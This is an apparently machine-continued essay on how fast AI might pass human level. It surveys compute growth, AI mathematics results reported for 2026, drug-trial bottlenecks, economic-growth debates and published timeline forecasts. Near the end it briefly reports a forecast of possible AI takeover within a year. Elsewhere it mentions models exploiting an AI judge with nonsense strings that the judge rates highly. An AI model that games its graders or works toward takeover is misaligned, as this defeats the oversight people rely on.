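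Machines can also use far more power than brains. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million human brains. Brains may well be more efficient, but even if an AI needed a thousand times as much power to do one person's work, the data centre could run 50,000 such AIs.

Genewein and colleagues also list copying and sharing among the advantages of machines. Raising and training a researcher takes more than twenty years, but a company can copy a trained AI, with everything it has learned, as fast as it can load it onto another machine. Identical copies can directly pool what they learn, and their owner can pause them, back them up or move them to better hardware. All these advantages grow as computers improve, while human brains stay the same.

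Machines may also have a disadvantage, according to the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence. People can take in and give out information only slowly, so they have to form compact, deep models of the world and of each other. A machine that can exchange huge amounts of data may never need to form such models. Training on human text seems to have given AI many of our concepts anyway, but it isn't clear that this is enough.

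Running an AI faster or making more copies of it doesn't guarantee better ideas. But machine intelligence is unlikely to stop naturally at the human level, because the constraints that set that level, such as the width of the birth canal, don't apply to machines.

### How likely is a plateau?

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stop improving around the human level, at least if we count what groups of AI systems can do together, but they are much less sure about individual systems. They report a fairly broad consensus that today's training methods aren't enough even for human-level AGI, and they expect real improvement to keep requiring new ideas as well as more computing power. Giving a current model more computing power to answer a question soon stops helping.

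Their argument about groups depends on how fast computing is growing. They estimate that computing power per dollar rises 1.5-fold a year, spending 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Together these give about 11-fold growth a year, which they round down to 10. If individual AI systems stopped at the human level and all of this growth went into running more of them, a company with 10,000 AI workers would have 10 million three years later. If those workers cooperated well, they could together meet the standard for superintelligence even if none of them was cleverer than a person.

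But large groups don't always work together well. In 1999 Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who discussed their moves online with help from four chess masters. Yudkowsky uses the game to show how badly people combine their thinking, since speech is slow and most of what one person knows never reaches the others. AI systems can exchange far more information, but copies of the same model also share its blind spots. Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question how much a group of near-identical systems can gain by working together, and on which kinds of problem. Groups could be superhuman at work that divides easily, such as testing thousands of drug candidates on a computer, but hardly better than one system at finding a single deep idea.

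Intelligence still has limits. Signals can't travel faster than light, and erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. No program can determine for every other program whether it will finish running. Playing provably perfect chess would require searching far more positions than any computer could, and the weather would remain hard to predict a month ahead however intelligent the forecaster. AIXI is a theoretical agent that adds planning to Solomonoff induction and gets the best possible average score over all computable tasks, but even it makes mistakes while it learns. Nobody can build it, because it isn't computable, and brute-force approximations need enormous increases in computing power for small gains.

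None of these limits is close to the human level, so we can infer little from them about a takeoff. A chess program doesn't need to play perfectly to beat every human. Yudkowsky compares arguing that AI must be safe because its intelligence is finite to arguing that a supernova must be safe because it isn't infinitely hot. What matters is how far above us the practical limit is, and Genewein and colleagues say nobody can reliably predict this. They don't rule out current methods reaching their limits by the end of the decade.

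### How games passed the human range

Chess and Go are the clearest cases in which AI has gone from below the human range to well above it. Chess programs took about thirty years to go from beating amateurs to beating the world champion in 1997. They then kept improving, and did not stay level with the best players for long. Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* notes that matches between people and AI are now pointless because AI wins every time.

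Progress was faster in Go. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, and in 2017 AlphaGo Zero beat that version of AlphaGo 100 games to none. Progress sped up as programs reached the level of the champions, when it should have slowed if human skill had been close to the limit of what is possible in Go.

AlphaGo also did more than play human moves with fewer mistakes. Its 37th move in the second game surprised the experts, and Lee later called it creative and beautiful. Genewein and colleagues classify this creativity using a scheme by the philosopher Margaret Boden, which separates new combinations of familiar ideas, discoveries within an existing set of rules, and the invention of new ways of thinking. Under this scheme, Move 37 was a discovery within the rules of Go, while quantum theory and Cubism were new ways of thinking.

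The results in games show that the best human performance is not a general limit on what is possible. They are weaker evidence about general intelligence, because a game's rules never change, every game has a clear winner, and a program can easily play millions of practice games. AI can also pass through the human range without pausing and still take a long time, as it did over thirty years in chess.

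### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a harder test, because it has no fixed list of moves and its best problems have gone unsolved for generations. AI has improved at it quickly. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. In 2025, researchers tried another DeepMind system, AlphaEvolve, on 67 research problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it made small improvements on the best known results for 23 of them, matched the best result on 36 and did worse on the rest. One of the mathematicians involved thought an expert might have got any one of these results with a few months' work.

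In September 2026, an internal OpenAI model resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* described the problem as the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved.

#### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It is about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function (the points where the function equals zero), which determine how the prime numbers are spread out. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the zeros lie in a strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. The hypothesis is that the zeros in this strip all lie on the line down its middle, where the real part is ½.

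AI went from a failed attempt at the Riemann hypothesis to helping prove it in about three months. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that a research version of Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had raised the share of zeros that provably lie on the critical line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. In October, OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, had never expected to see even the October result in his lifetime. He told Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (2026) that the full proof was "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

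Alpöge's proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted, and several independently written checkers accepted every step. Two of those checkers have themselves been formally proved never to accept a false proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also confirmed that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

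Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude both contributed to the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov had used a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and that he isn't yet an expert in the parts it worked out.

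People may be able to prove the Riemann hypothesis without AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had shown other mathematicians a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, months before Alpöge's announcement. Mathematicians are still working through Masullo's draft. If it is correct, Alpöge's AI-assisted proof shows that AI working with a good mathematician has reached the top of the human range, but not that it has passed it.

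The speed is more striking. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Forecasters with strong track records had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026.

#### Hundreds of problems at once

OpenAI's mathematical results are better evidence that AI has passed the human range in some respects. On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts by one unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. The manuscripts cover algebra, number theory, logic, topology and theoretical computer science, and include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central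 problem in computer science, and a solution to the free group factor problem, open since the 1940s. No mathematician has ever worked at that level across so many fields, or at that speed.

OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so roughly 9% led to a published result. The success rate could be higher, since International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough. The model made mistakes. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results had a version in Lean.

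A low success rate matters little when a proof checker can reject the failures, but many fields have no such check. If the model had proposed 4,000 business strategies and 9% of them were brilliant, someone would still have had to identify the brilliant ones.

Anthropic's most recent result involved much less human help. On 2 December 2026 it posted a five-page paper, with Claude as the author, that settles the invariant subspace problem, as the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026). The problem is about linear operators, which generalise matrices. Rotating a globe in three-dimensional space leaves its axis in place, so the axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on the standard infinite-dimensional space (a separable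 complex Hilbert space) has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. An internal Anthropic model constructed an operator that has none, and proof checkers accepted a formal version of the argument.

That paper is five pages long, short enough for specialists to study closely, yet none of them had found the argument. This fits Deutsch's view that people can understand what an AI discovers. It also shows why understanding those discoveries does little to keep people from falling behind, since the argument was harder to find than to follow.

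#### Solving and understanding

The Riemann proof is at the other extreme. Alpöge has said that a machine-written draft in ordinary mathematical language ran to more than 250,000 pages. At ten minutes a page, reading it would take about 21 years of full-time work. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (2026) points out that people could once check a proof only by following its reasoning, so a proof that convinced them also explained why the result was true. Lean can now certify a proof that nobody yet understands. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he was presenting a complete argument before mastering much of the surrounding mathematics.

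Two months earlier, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had objected to the race to solve famous problems. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), they accepted that AI can now solve major problems. But they argued that solutions are only a proxy for the understanding mathematicians really want, and that AI companies harm the field when they treat its great problems as a benchmark.

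This is a strong objection to measuring mathematical progress by the number of solved problems. It is a weaker argument that AI's ability is limited, because a system that solves problems nobody else could solve is very capable whether or not anyone learns from it. But understanding does matter for the abstraction barrier. In March 2026, Tao said that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expected a proof to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. If Alpöge's proof contains a new concept of that kind, and Claude supplied it, that would be good evidence that training on human work doesn't confine AI to human ideas. If the proof is an enormous calculation with familiar tools, the barrier could still exist. Nobody can tell yet, because the proof is so long and rough.

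It is also unclear how far the ability extends beyond mathematics. Understanding AI suggests that AI might be able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Planning a wedding means dealing with vague wishes and difficult relatives, and no software can check the plan as it can check a proof. Improving an algorithm is more like mathematics, but AI research also involves deciding what is worth researching, which is more like planning a wedding.

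## Whether faster AI research means faster science

AI research happens on computers, and researchers can often find out within hours whether an idea worked. Most of science and technology is slower. A chemist has to make the compound, an engineer has to build the bridge, and a doctor has to wait to see whether the patient gets better. The claim that AGI won't speed up progress is strongest for these slower fields. Someone could accept that AI research will keep accelerating itself and still deny that the rest of science will go much faster.

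### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues separate two kinds of capability. Narrow capabilities help to improve AI algorithms, for example by making training code run faster. Broad capabilities produce value in the rest of the economy, for example by running a clinic well. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so only they count towards self-sustaining acceleration. How fast the broad ones improve depends on how much of the algorithmic progress reaches them:

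pace of broad capabilities = pass-through × pace of algorithmic efficiency

Pass-through is the percentage by which broad capabilities rise when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. Suppose that with each doubling of efficiency, algorithmic progress gets 15% faster but pass-through falls by 19%. After ten doublings, algorithms are improving four times as fast as at the start, but pass-through has fallen to an eighth of its initial value, so broad capabilities are improving only half as fast.

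The pass-through could fall if ordinary training is enough for AI to surpass people at optimising algorithms but there is too little data to train other skills. Cunningham and colleagues find no sign of a fall so far, because scores on Epoch's capability index have risen steadily with the logarithm of training compute. But the index is built from benchmarks, so it is a poor guide to skills that no benchmark tests.

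The line between the two kinds isn't sharp. Cunningham and colleagues think an early acceleration would probably include most work that is easy to check, such as software, games and mathematics. They suggest that AI might solve old mathematical puzzles and find new materials by computation while messier fields make little progress.

### Skills that need practice

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) gives a reason to expect the messier fields to lag. Reed argues that an AI improving itself inside a data centre would keep getting better at the company's tests without getting much better at anything else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

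Reed's first premise is that AI becomes good at what it practises. He points to Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI models. Mechanize says an engineer spends about a week on each environment to fix one failure noticed in a leading model. Reed thinks that if practice at one task carried over widely to others, AI companies would have shown it by now.

Reed's second premise is that for most work, AI companies have nothing for their models to practise on. Programmers leave their actual work on the internet because programs are text, while other people mostly leave descriptions of theirs. A model can learn from strategy forums to write persuasive advice about the card game Dominion and still play it badly, and learning to predict the text of a president's biography doesn't teach anyone how to become president. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary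 instead of games.

One reply is that better algorithms could learn from far fewer examples, as people do. Reed answers that this doesn't help when there are no relevant examples. But people start jobs that nobody has documented and are useful within months, because they learn as they go. An AI that learned as well as they do could learn such jobs after it was deployed. Reed doubts that researchers could develop such a learner without a varied set of real problems to test it on. But they could train a system on a hundred games and programming languages and measure how quickly it picks up an unfamiliar one. That would be a fair test of learning, even if it showed little about how the system would handle a hostile negotiation.

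Skills might also transfer more suddenly than Reed expects. A reader of his essay raised "grokking", in which a neural network memorises its training examples for a long time and then abruptly starts getting new ones right. Researchers first saw this in small networks learning arithmetic, where there is a simple rule to find. We can only guess whether managing a company has a comparable rule, and the reader accepted that nobody knows where the threshold for a sudden jump would be.

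Simulated practice is a more promising way round the shortage. In the October 2025 interview with Patel, Karpathy suggested that one language model could set harder and harder problems for another, much as AlphaGo improved by playing itself. But the answers are hard to score. Reed cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half the code changes that an automatic grader accepts on a well-known software benchmark. A second model could act as the judge, but according to Mowshowitz's summary of another part of the interview, a model that trains against a judge for too long can find nonsense strings that the judge rates highly.

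Reed also thinks some practice data can't exist in advance. Customers reveal their preferences only when someone offers them a product, so no simulator can contain those preferences beforehand. This is a good argument about business and politics, but a weaker one about natural science, because molecules' behavior doesn't shift the way people's preferences do. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades, and it has since predicted more than 200 million others without needing new experimental data for each one.

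Reed expects superintelligence to come eventually, either through slow, expensive use of AI across the economy or through companies rebuilding parts of the economy to collect practice data themselves. His argument is about how long this will take, and it would fail if AI companies could gather that data quickly.

### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect much more of the acceleration to reach the rest of science. They think that once AI matches human researchers, a century's worth of technological progress will probably happen within a decade. If technology had advanced at that pace from 1925, people would have landed on the Moon in 1929.

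MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of human remote researchers who could contribute as much. Training compute for leading models was growing about 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, for a combined growth of more than tenfold a year. They estimate that the cost of running a model of fixed ability falls at about the same rate. The computing power available for running models also grows about 2.5-fold a year. If both gains went entirely into running more copies, the number of AI researchers would grow about 25-fold a year. The number of human researchers grows by at most 4% a year.

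A 25-fold rise is growth of 2,400%, or 600 times 4%. This growth matters little while AI does a small part of the research. But if AI's effort equalled that of all human researchers and kept growing at anything like this rate, total research effort would soon be far larger than ever before.

#### Can more effort outrun harder problems?

MacAskill and Moorhouse test whether that is enough with the standard equation from the economics of innovation, where A now stands for the level of technology as a whole instead of algorithmic efficiency. They set λ at 0.75, so that 100 times as many researchers make progress about 30 times as fast, and β at 2.4 to match the historical record. These values give an r of only 0.31, so technology as a whole is very far from sustaining its own acceleration. The extra speed has to come from AI effort that keeps growing for other reasons.

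With research effort growing by 4% a year, the equation gives technological progress of 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. For progress to be ten times as fast, effort first has to jump 21.5-fold, because 21.5^0.75 is 10. It then has to grow by 40% a year to keep up with the increasing difficulty. That growth multiplies effort by another 29 over the decade, for a total increase of about 620-fold.

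Their conservative scenario easily provides this. It assumes that training runs stop growing, that AI research has no runaway feedback, and that AI research effort grows only fivefold a year. Over ten years, that growth still produces a ten-million-fold increase, enough for more than 300 years of progress at the usual rate. To allow for laboratories and physical work that can't grow as fast as cognitive effort, they raise the requirement to a 10,000-fold increase, which the conservative scenario still exceeds by a factor of a thousand.

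The result depends heavily on whether so many researchers could all be useful. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a different model, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. In this model, researchers first do the tasks that can be done in parallel, which leaves tasks that must be done one after another. Each tenfold increase in research effort then adds about 2.6 percentage points to the annual growth rate of technology. A ten-million-fold increase raises growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, which is 13 times as fast, but this ignores the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that once this difficulty is included, the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear.

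They have several answers to the objection that experiments will hold up progress. AI systems could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human thought on designing the most informative experiments, and could get more out of old data. There would also be a strong incentive to build more laboratories. Overall progress is an average, so rapid gains in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could make up for slow ones in particle physics and medicine. The last answer is the least reassuring, because an average might show a huge speedup if mathematics went a thousand times as fast, even if medicine stood still.

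#### Criticism of the growth figures

Critics have objected that the comparison with human researchers counts the better computers and software that AI gets each year but not the better tools that people get. Including those tools changes little. If they made people 5% more productive every year, human research effort would grow by about 9% a year, and AI's would still grow more than 250 times as fast.

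A bigger problem is that the trends depend on each other. If algorithms stopped improving, investors would have less reason to pay for more chips, so several sources of growth could stop together. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that total research effort would grow much faster than before even if AI's growth slowed by a factor of 100. That is true, but it would still grow too slowly for their forecast. A hundredth of 2,400% is 24% a year, which multiplies effort less than ninefold in a decade, when the forecast needs 620-fold.

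The critics also reject the use of benchmarks to predict when AI will match human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse relied on tests of science questions, software repairs and machine learning tasks lasting up to about four hours, though they acknowledged that researchers also have to choose directions, work with other teams and wait days for results. Nobody had shown that high scores on such tests predict good performance in the rest of research, and the questions may have been in some models' training data.

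In 2025 the critics could also point out that language models did badly on new mathematics problems. That is no longer true, but the progress doesn't settle the dispute, because proofs are unusually easy to check. We would expect this success whether AI's abilities were becoming broad or only its narrow abilities were accelerating.

### One drug, stage by stage

MacAskill and Moorhouse name drug development as a field where slow experiments will make progress less explosive. The drug rentosertib is a good case for seeing which parts of the work AI can shorten. It is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Existing drugs can slow the disease but not reverse it.

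AI did much of the early intellectual work on rentosertib. According to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026), one of the company's AI systems identified a protein called TNIK as a target, and another generated and refined a molecule to block it. Zuojun Xu, who leads the trial, says in Insilico Medicine's September announcement (2026) that nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before.

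The drug then had to be tested in people. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports the results of a trial with 71 patients. After 12 weeks, those taking the 60 mg daily dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more on average than at the start, while those taking a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The company gave the first dose in the final trial, Phase 3, in September 2026. It plans to treat 320 patients at 47 Chinese hospitals and clinics for 52 weeks and measure how much lung capacity they lose. Xu expects approval three to four years after Phase 3 began if things go well.

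| Stage | What it needs | What better thinking can shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Data about the disease | Most of it |
| Designing a molecule | Chemistry and laboratory tests | The design, but only some of the tests |
| Early trial in patients | 71 patients, 12 weeks of treatment | The planning and analysis |
| Phase 3 trial | 320 patients, 52 weeks of treatment | Recruitment and analysis, but not the treatment |
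| Approval | A regulator's review | Preparing and assessing the evidence |

Each patient's year of treatment accounts for a quarter to a third of the time Xu expects approval to take. If AI halved the rest, approval would take two to two and a half years, and it would still take a year even if AI eliminated the rest entirely. Regulators also have their own timetables. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that even during the pandemic, a key American meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its Phase 3 results.

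A larger trial could be shorter. If the drug's benefit builds up steadily, halving the length of treatment halves the difference between the two groups. Distinguishing that smaller difference from chance takes about four times as many patients, or 1,280 instead of 320. But that many patients would be hard to find for a rare disease, and a six-month trial can't detect a side effect that appears in the tenth month.

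An accurate simulation of the body could in principle replace the trial, but someone would have to check it against real patients, and there is no long record of what happens to people with fibrosis when a drug blocks TNIK. This is the kind of data gap Reed describes, and here it has nothing to do with markets or preferences.

AI could still transform medicine without making any trial shorter. A failed drug can waste years of trials, so choosing better candidates would save much time, and Insilico already uses AI to predict how its trials will turn out. AI could also find many good drugs at once. If a hundred of them entered Phase 3 together, the first would arrive no sooner, but patients might get a hundred new treatments four years later. Trial length limits progress more when each discovery depends on the last one. However clever its researchers were, a research programme that needed the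 result of one 52-week trial before it could design the next would complete at most ten in a decade.

### Tinkering and wide use

New technology may also have to spread before anyone can improve on it. Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (2026) raises this as a reason why even a very intelligent AI might take a long time to transform technology. People normally find the next advance by tinkering with the current one, and many of them have to work with it before someone has the necessary insights. If each new level of technology takes more than a year to spread, even a very intelligent AI can't produce a hundred levels in one year.

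Alexander replies that the time between levels can't be fixed, because history has already sped up enormously. People discovered more between 2025 and 2026 than in the century from 4100 to 4000 BC. He is right, but the time shrank over thousands of years, as populations grew and ideas began to travel faster. Fitting a hundred years of progress into one year would leave less than four days for each year's worth. Software can spread to millions of AI systems in four days, but new machines can't, because someone has to build them first. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, high-tech factories and power plants usually take one to three years to build, and even Tesla's Shanghai factory, which was built unusually quickly, took ten months.

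Alexander still thinks the spread of technology could be a limit, and he allows for it in his forecasts. He defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives even odds that AI will be clearly smarter than the greatest human geniuses in most fields within four years of AGI. He also gives even odds that within ten years AI could produce a century of technology in a year, if it had its own laboratories and factories, and a 25% chance that this will take less than two years.

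### Will it show up in economic growth?

Karpathy expects AI to spread so gradually that economic growth will stay at about 2% a year. He told Patel that he had looked for the effect of computers and mobile phones in gross domestic product (GDP) figures and couldn't find it. The first iPhone seemed like a major event, but it didn't yet have an app store, and its effects came slowly enough to blend into the existing trend.

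Patel objected that AGI, unlike a phone, would be labour itself. He compared it to the arrival of billions of capable people who could start companies and invent things without anyone having to find a place for them. He also pointed out that growth has sped up before, from about 0.2% a year to 2% with the Industrial Revolution, though no single invention caused it. Karpathy answered that computers were labour too, since they took over calculation and clerical jobs. He doubted the quality of the older records and thought Patel was assuming a sudden jump.

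Patel's other examples were Hong Kong and Shenzhen, which grew by more than 10% a year for decades. Their growth shows that an economy can absorb change at that speed, but they were catching up and could copy technology that already existed elsewhere. An economy at the frontier would have to invent new technology.

Part of the disagreement is about how much of the economy AGI could take over without robots. Karpathy guessed that 10% to 20% of the economy is knowledge work that someone could do from home. Mowshowitz puts the share at about 75% of economic value, including the knowledge work in jobs that are only partly knowledge work. Suppose AI did all of this work at almost no cost, the people who used to do it moved to the remaining work, and output rose in proportion. If knowledge work is 15% of the economy, output would rise by a factor of 1/0.85, or about 1.2. If it is 75%, output would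 quadruple. The table shows how much this would add to yearly growth, depending on how long the change took.

| Knowledge work's share of the economy | Change takes 10 years | Change takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.6 points | 0.5 points |
| 75% | 15 points | 4.7 points |

Only the case with slow change and a low share comes close to Karpathy's forecast. His view could also hold if AI merely replaced older sources of growth that were running out, as he thinks earlier technologies did. The calculation leaves out any inventions made by the AI systems, the main reason Patel expects growth to take off. It also assumes that people could easily move to other work, which would be hard if the change took only ten years.

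So far, the effects on business have been small. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. This supports Karpathy's point that companies adopt new tools slowly, but people have to learn to use these tools, and Patel's argument is about AI that could do the job without a human user.

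## Whether it could happen within two years

In October 2025, Karpathy told Patel that AGI was about a decade away. In November 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027* and head of the AI Futures Project, wrote that the intelligence explosion now seemed likely to happen in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). But Karpathy's estimate covers only the time until AGI arrives, so someone could accept it and still expect far superhuman AI a year after that, though Karpathy himself expects "business as usual". When he later changed his mind about coding agents, he was judging what they can do, not giving a new date for AGI.

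### What each forecast times

In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a chance of 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement (Clark 2026, *Automating AI Research*). The forecast doesn't cover how long a takeoff would last after full automation arrives.

Clark argues that most AI research consists of scaling up a system that works, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which rarely takes a radical new idea. AI is already good at much of the engineering. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce a paper's results from its code, the best score rose from 21.5% in 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. PostTrainBench is closer to building a successor, because agents train small open models to do better on other benchmarks. In April 2026 the best agents scored 25% to 28%, about half the 51% scored by human researchers'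 versions of the same models. Clark thinks AI can't yet invent radical new ideas, so the forecast depends on research not needing many of them.

In *My AI Opinions*, from June 2026, Alexander gives AGI, which he defines as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034. He separately gives a 25% chance that AI will surpass the top human geniuses in most fields within one year of AGI, a 50% chance within four years, and a 75% chance within ten. This puts his chance for two years between 25% and 50%. He reasons that in many fields AI went from below a child's level to expert level in a few years, and that the distance from experts to geniuses is smaller. However, there is less training data at the genius level.

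Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, gave the most alarming forecast. Speaking for himself in November 2026, he said there was a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano also considers an AI takeover possible within 6 to 12 months. Christiano was forecasting events, and a disaster might not require AI that surpasses people at everything. According to Mother Jones, even most people who worry about such risks expect them to be a few years away.

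In *Takeoff Forecast*, written for the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated that AI would take about a year to get from superhuman coding to superintelligence. In the project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Each forecaster puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

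Davidson's earlier estimates also depend on the starting point. He gave a 50% chance that AI would go from being able to do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to all of them in less than three years, but only a 30% chance that it would make the same jump for the tasks in AI research. He expected AI research to have already sped up by the time AI could do 20% of the economy's tasks.

| Forecast | Start | End | Time or odds |
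|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy | October 2025 | AGI | About ten years |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI research without people | 60% or more by the end of 2028 |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | Possible within 6 to 12 months |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Superhuman coder | AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task | About one year |
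| Alexander | AGI | AI smarter than top geniuses in 90% of fields | 25% under one year, 50% under four |
| Alexander | AGI | AI that could produce a century of technology in a year | 25% under two years, 50% under ten |
| Davidson | AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI able to do all of them | 25% under one year, 50% under three |
| Davidson | AI able to do 20% of AI research | AI able to do all of it | 10% under one year, 30% under three |

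Clark's and Karpathy's forecasts could both be right if AI takes over AI research by 2028 but needs until 2035 to learn most other jobs. The feedback loop would have to be weak, though, because AI would still take seven years to learn those jobs after research was fully automated.

Other disagreements are real. Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff starts before AGI, with an AI that is superhuman only at coding, and ends at a higher level than Alexander's top geniuses. Yet they expected it to take only a quarter as long as the period to which Alexander gives even odds. Mowshowitz also disagrees slightly with the November forecast. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

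### How AI 2027 arrived at one year

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long each step would take by dividing the time people would need without AI by the speed-up from AI. The first step goes from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. They define a superhuman coder as an AI whose agents each code 30 times as fast as a company's best coder, when the company uses 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has researchers. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for the whole job of research.

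They considered four possibilities for this step:

| What the coder still lacks | Probability | Time for people alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or almost nothing | 15% | None |
| Practice on new tasks that take no more computing power than before | 25% | 2 years |
| Practice on tasks that take much more computing power | 30% | About 5 years |
| A scientific advance, such as learning from less data | 30% | About 5 years |

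They simplified this to a 15% chance that it takes no time and otherwise a median of four years, so the overall median is about 3.4 years.

AI would speed up research as a whole much less than it speeds up coding. A superhuman coder might write code 100 times as fast, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. So Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that research would go 5 times as fast, rising to 25 times once AI could do the whole job. If the speed-up rises by a steady percentage as the work gets done, research that would take humans 3.4 years would take about four months. Their simulation gave a similar result (0.3 years), while four outside forecasters estimated about seven months (0.55 years).

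The later steps use the same method with much weaker inputs. The second step had a median of 19 years and an 80% interval from 2.3 to 380 years, while the last had a median of 95 years and an interval from 2.4 to a million years. Starting from a superhuman coder in March 2027, the forecasters' median date for superintelligence was April 2028, about one year later, but the 80% interval ran from June 2027 to beyond 2100, or from three months to more than seventy years. In December 2025 the forecasters added a note that the forecast relied substantially on intuition.

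### The AI Futures Model

The group replaced that forecast with the AI Futures Model in December 2025. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At first, the forecasters estimated when this would happen by extrapolating the trend in METR's time horizons, but nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up coding.

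A simplified version of the coding method needs only three numbers. Let U be how many times as fast engineers at AI companies work with AI. With no help from AI, U is 1, so the forecasters assume that U − 1 grows exponentially. In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated that U was 2, that U − 1 doubled every five months, and that U would be 20 when the Automated Coder arrived. U − 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

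log2(19) × 5 months = 21 months

This puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. Kokotajlo's overall forecast, which also used the full model and other evidence, was November 2027.

In the full model, automation speeds up research, which brings later milestones closer. After the Automated Coder milestone, much of the pace of progress depends on AI's research taste. The August version also accounts for the time needed to train new AI models, which made its takeoffs somewhat slower.

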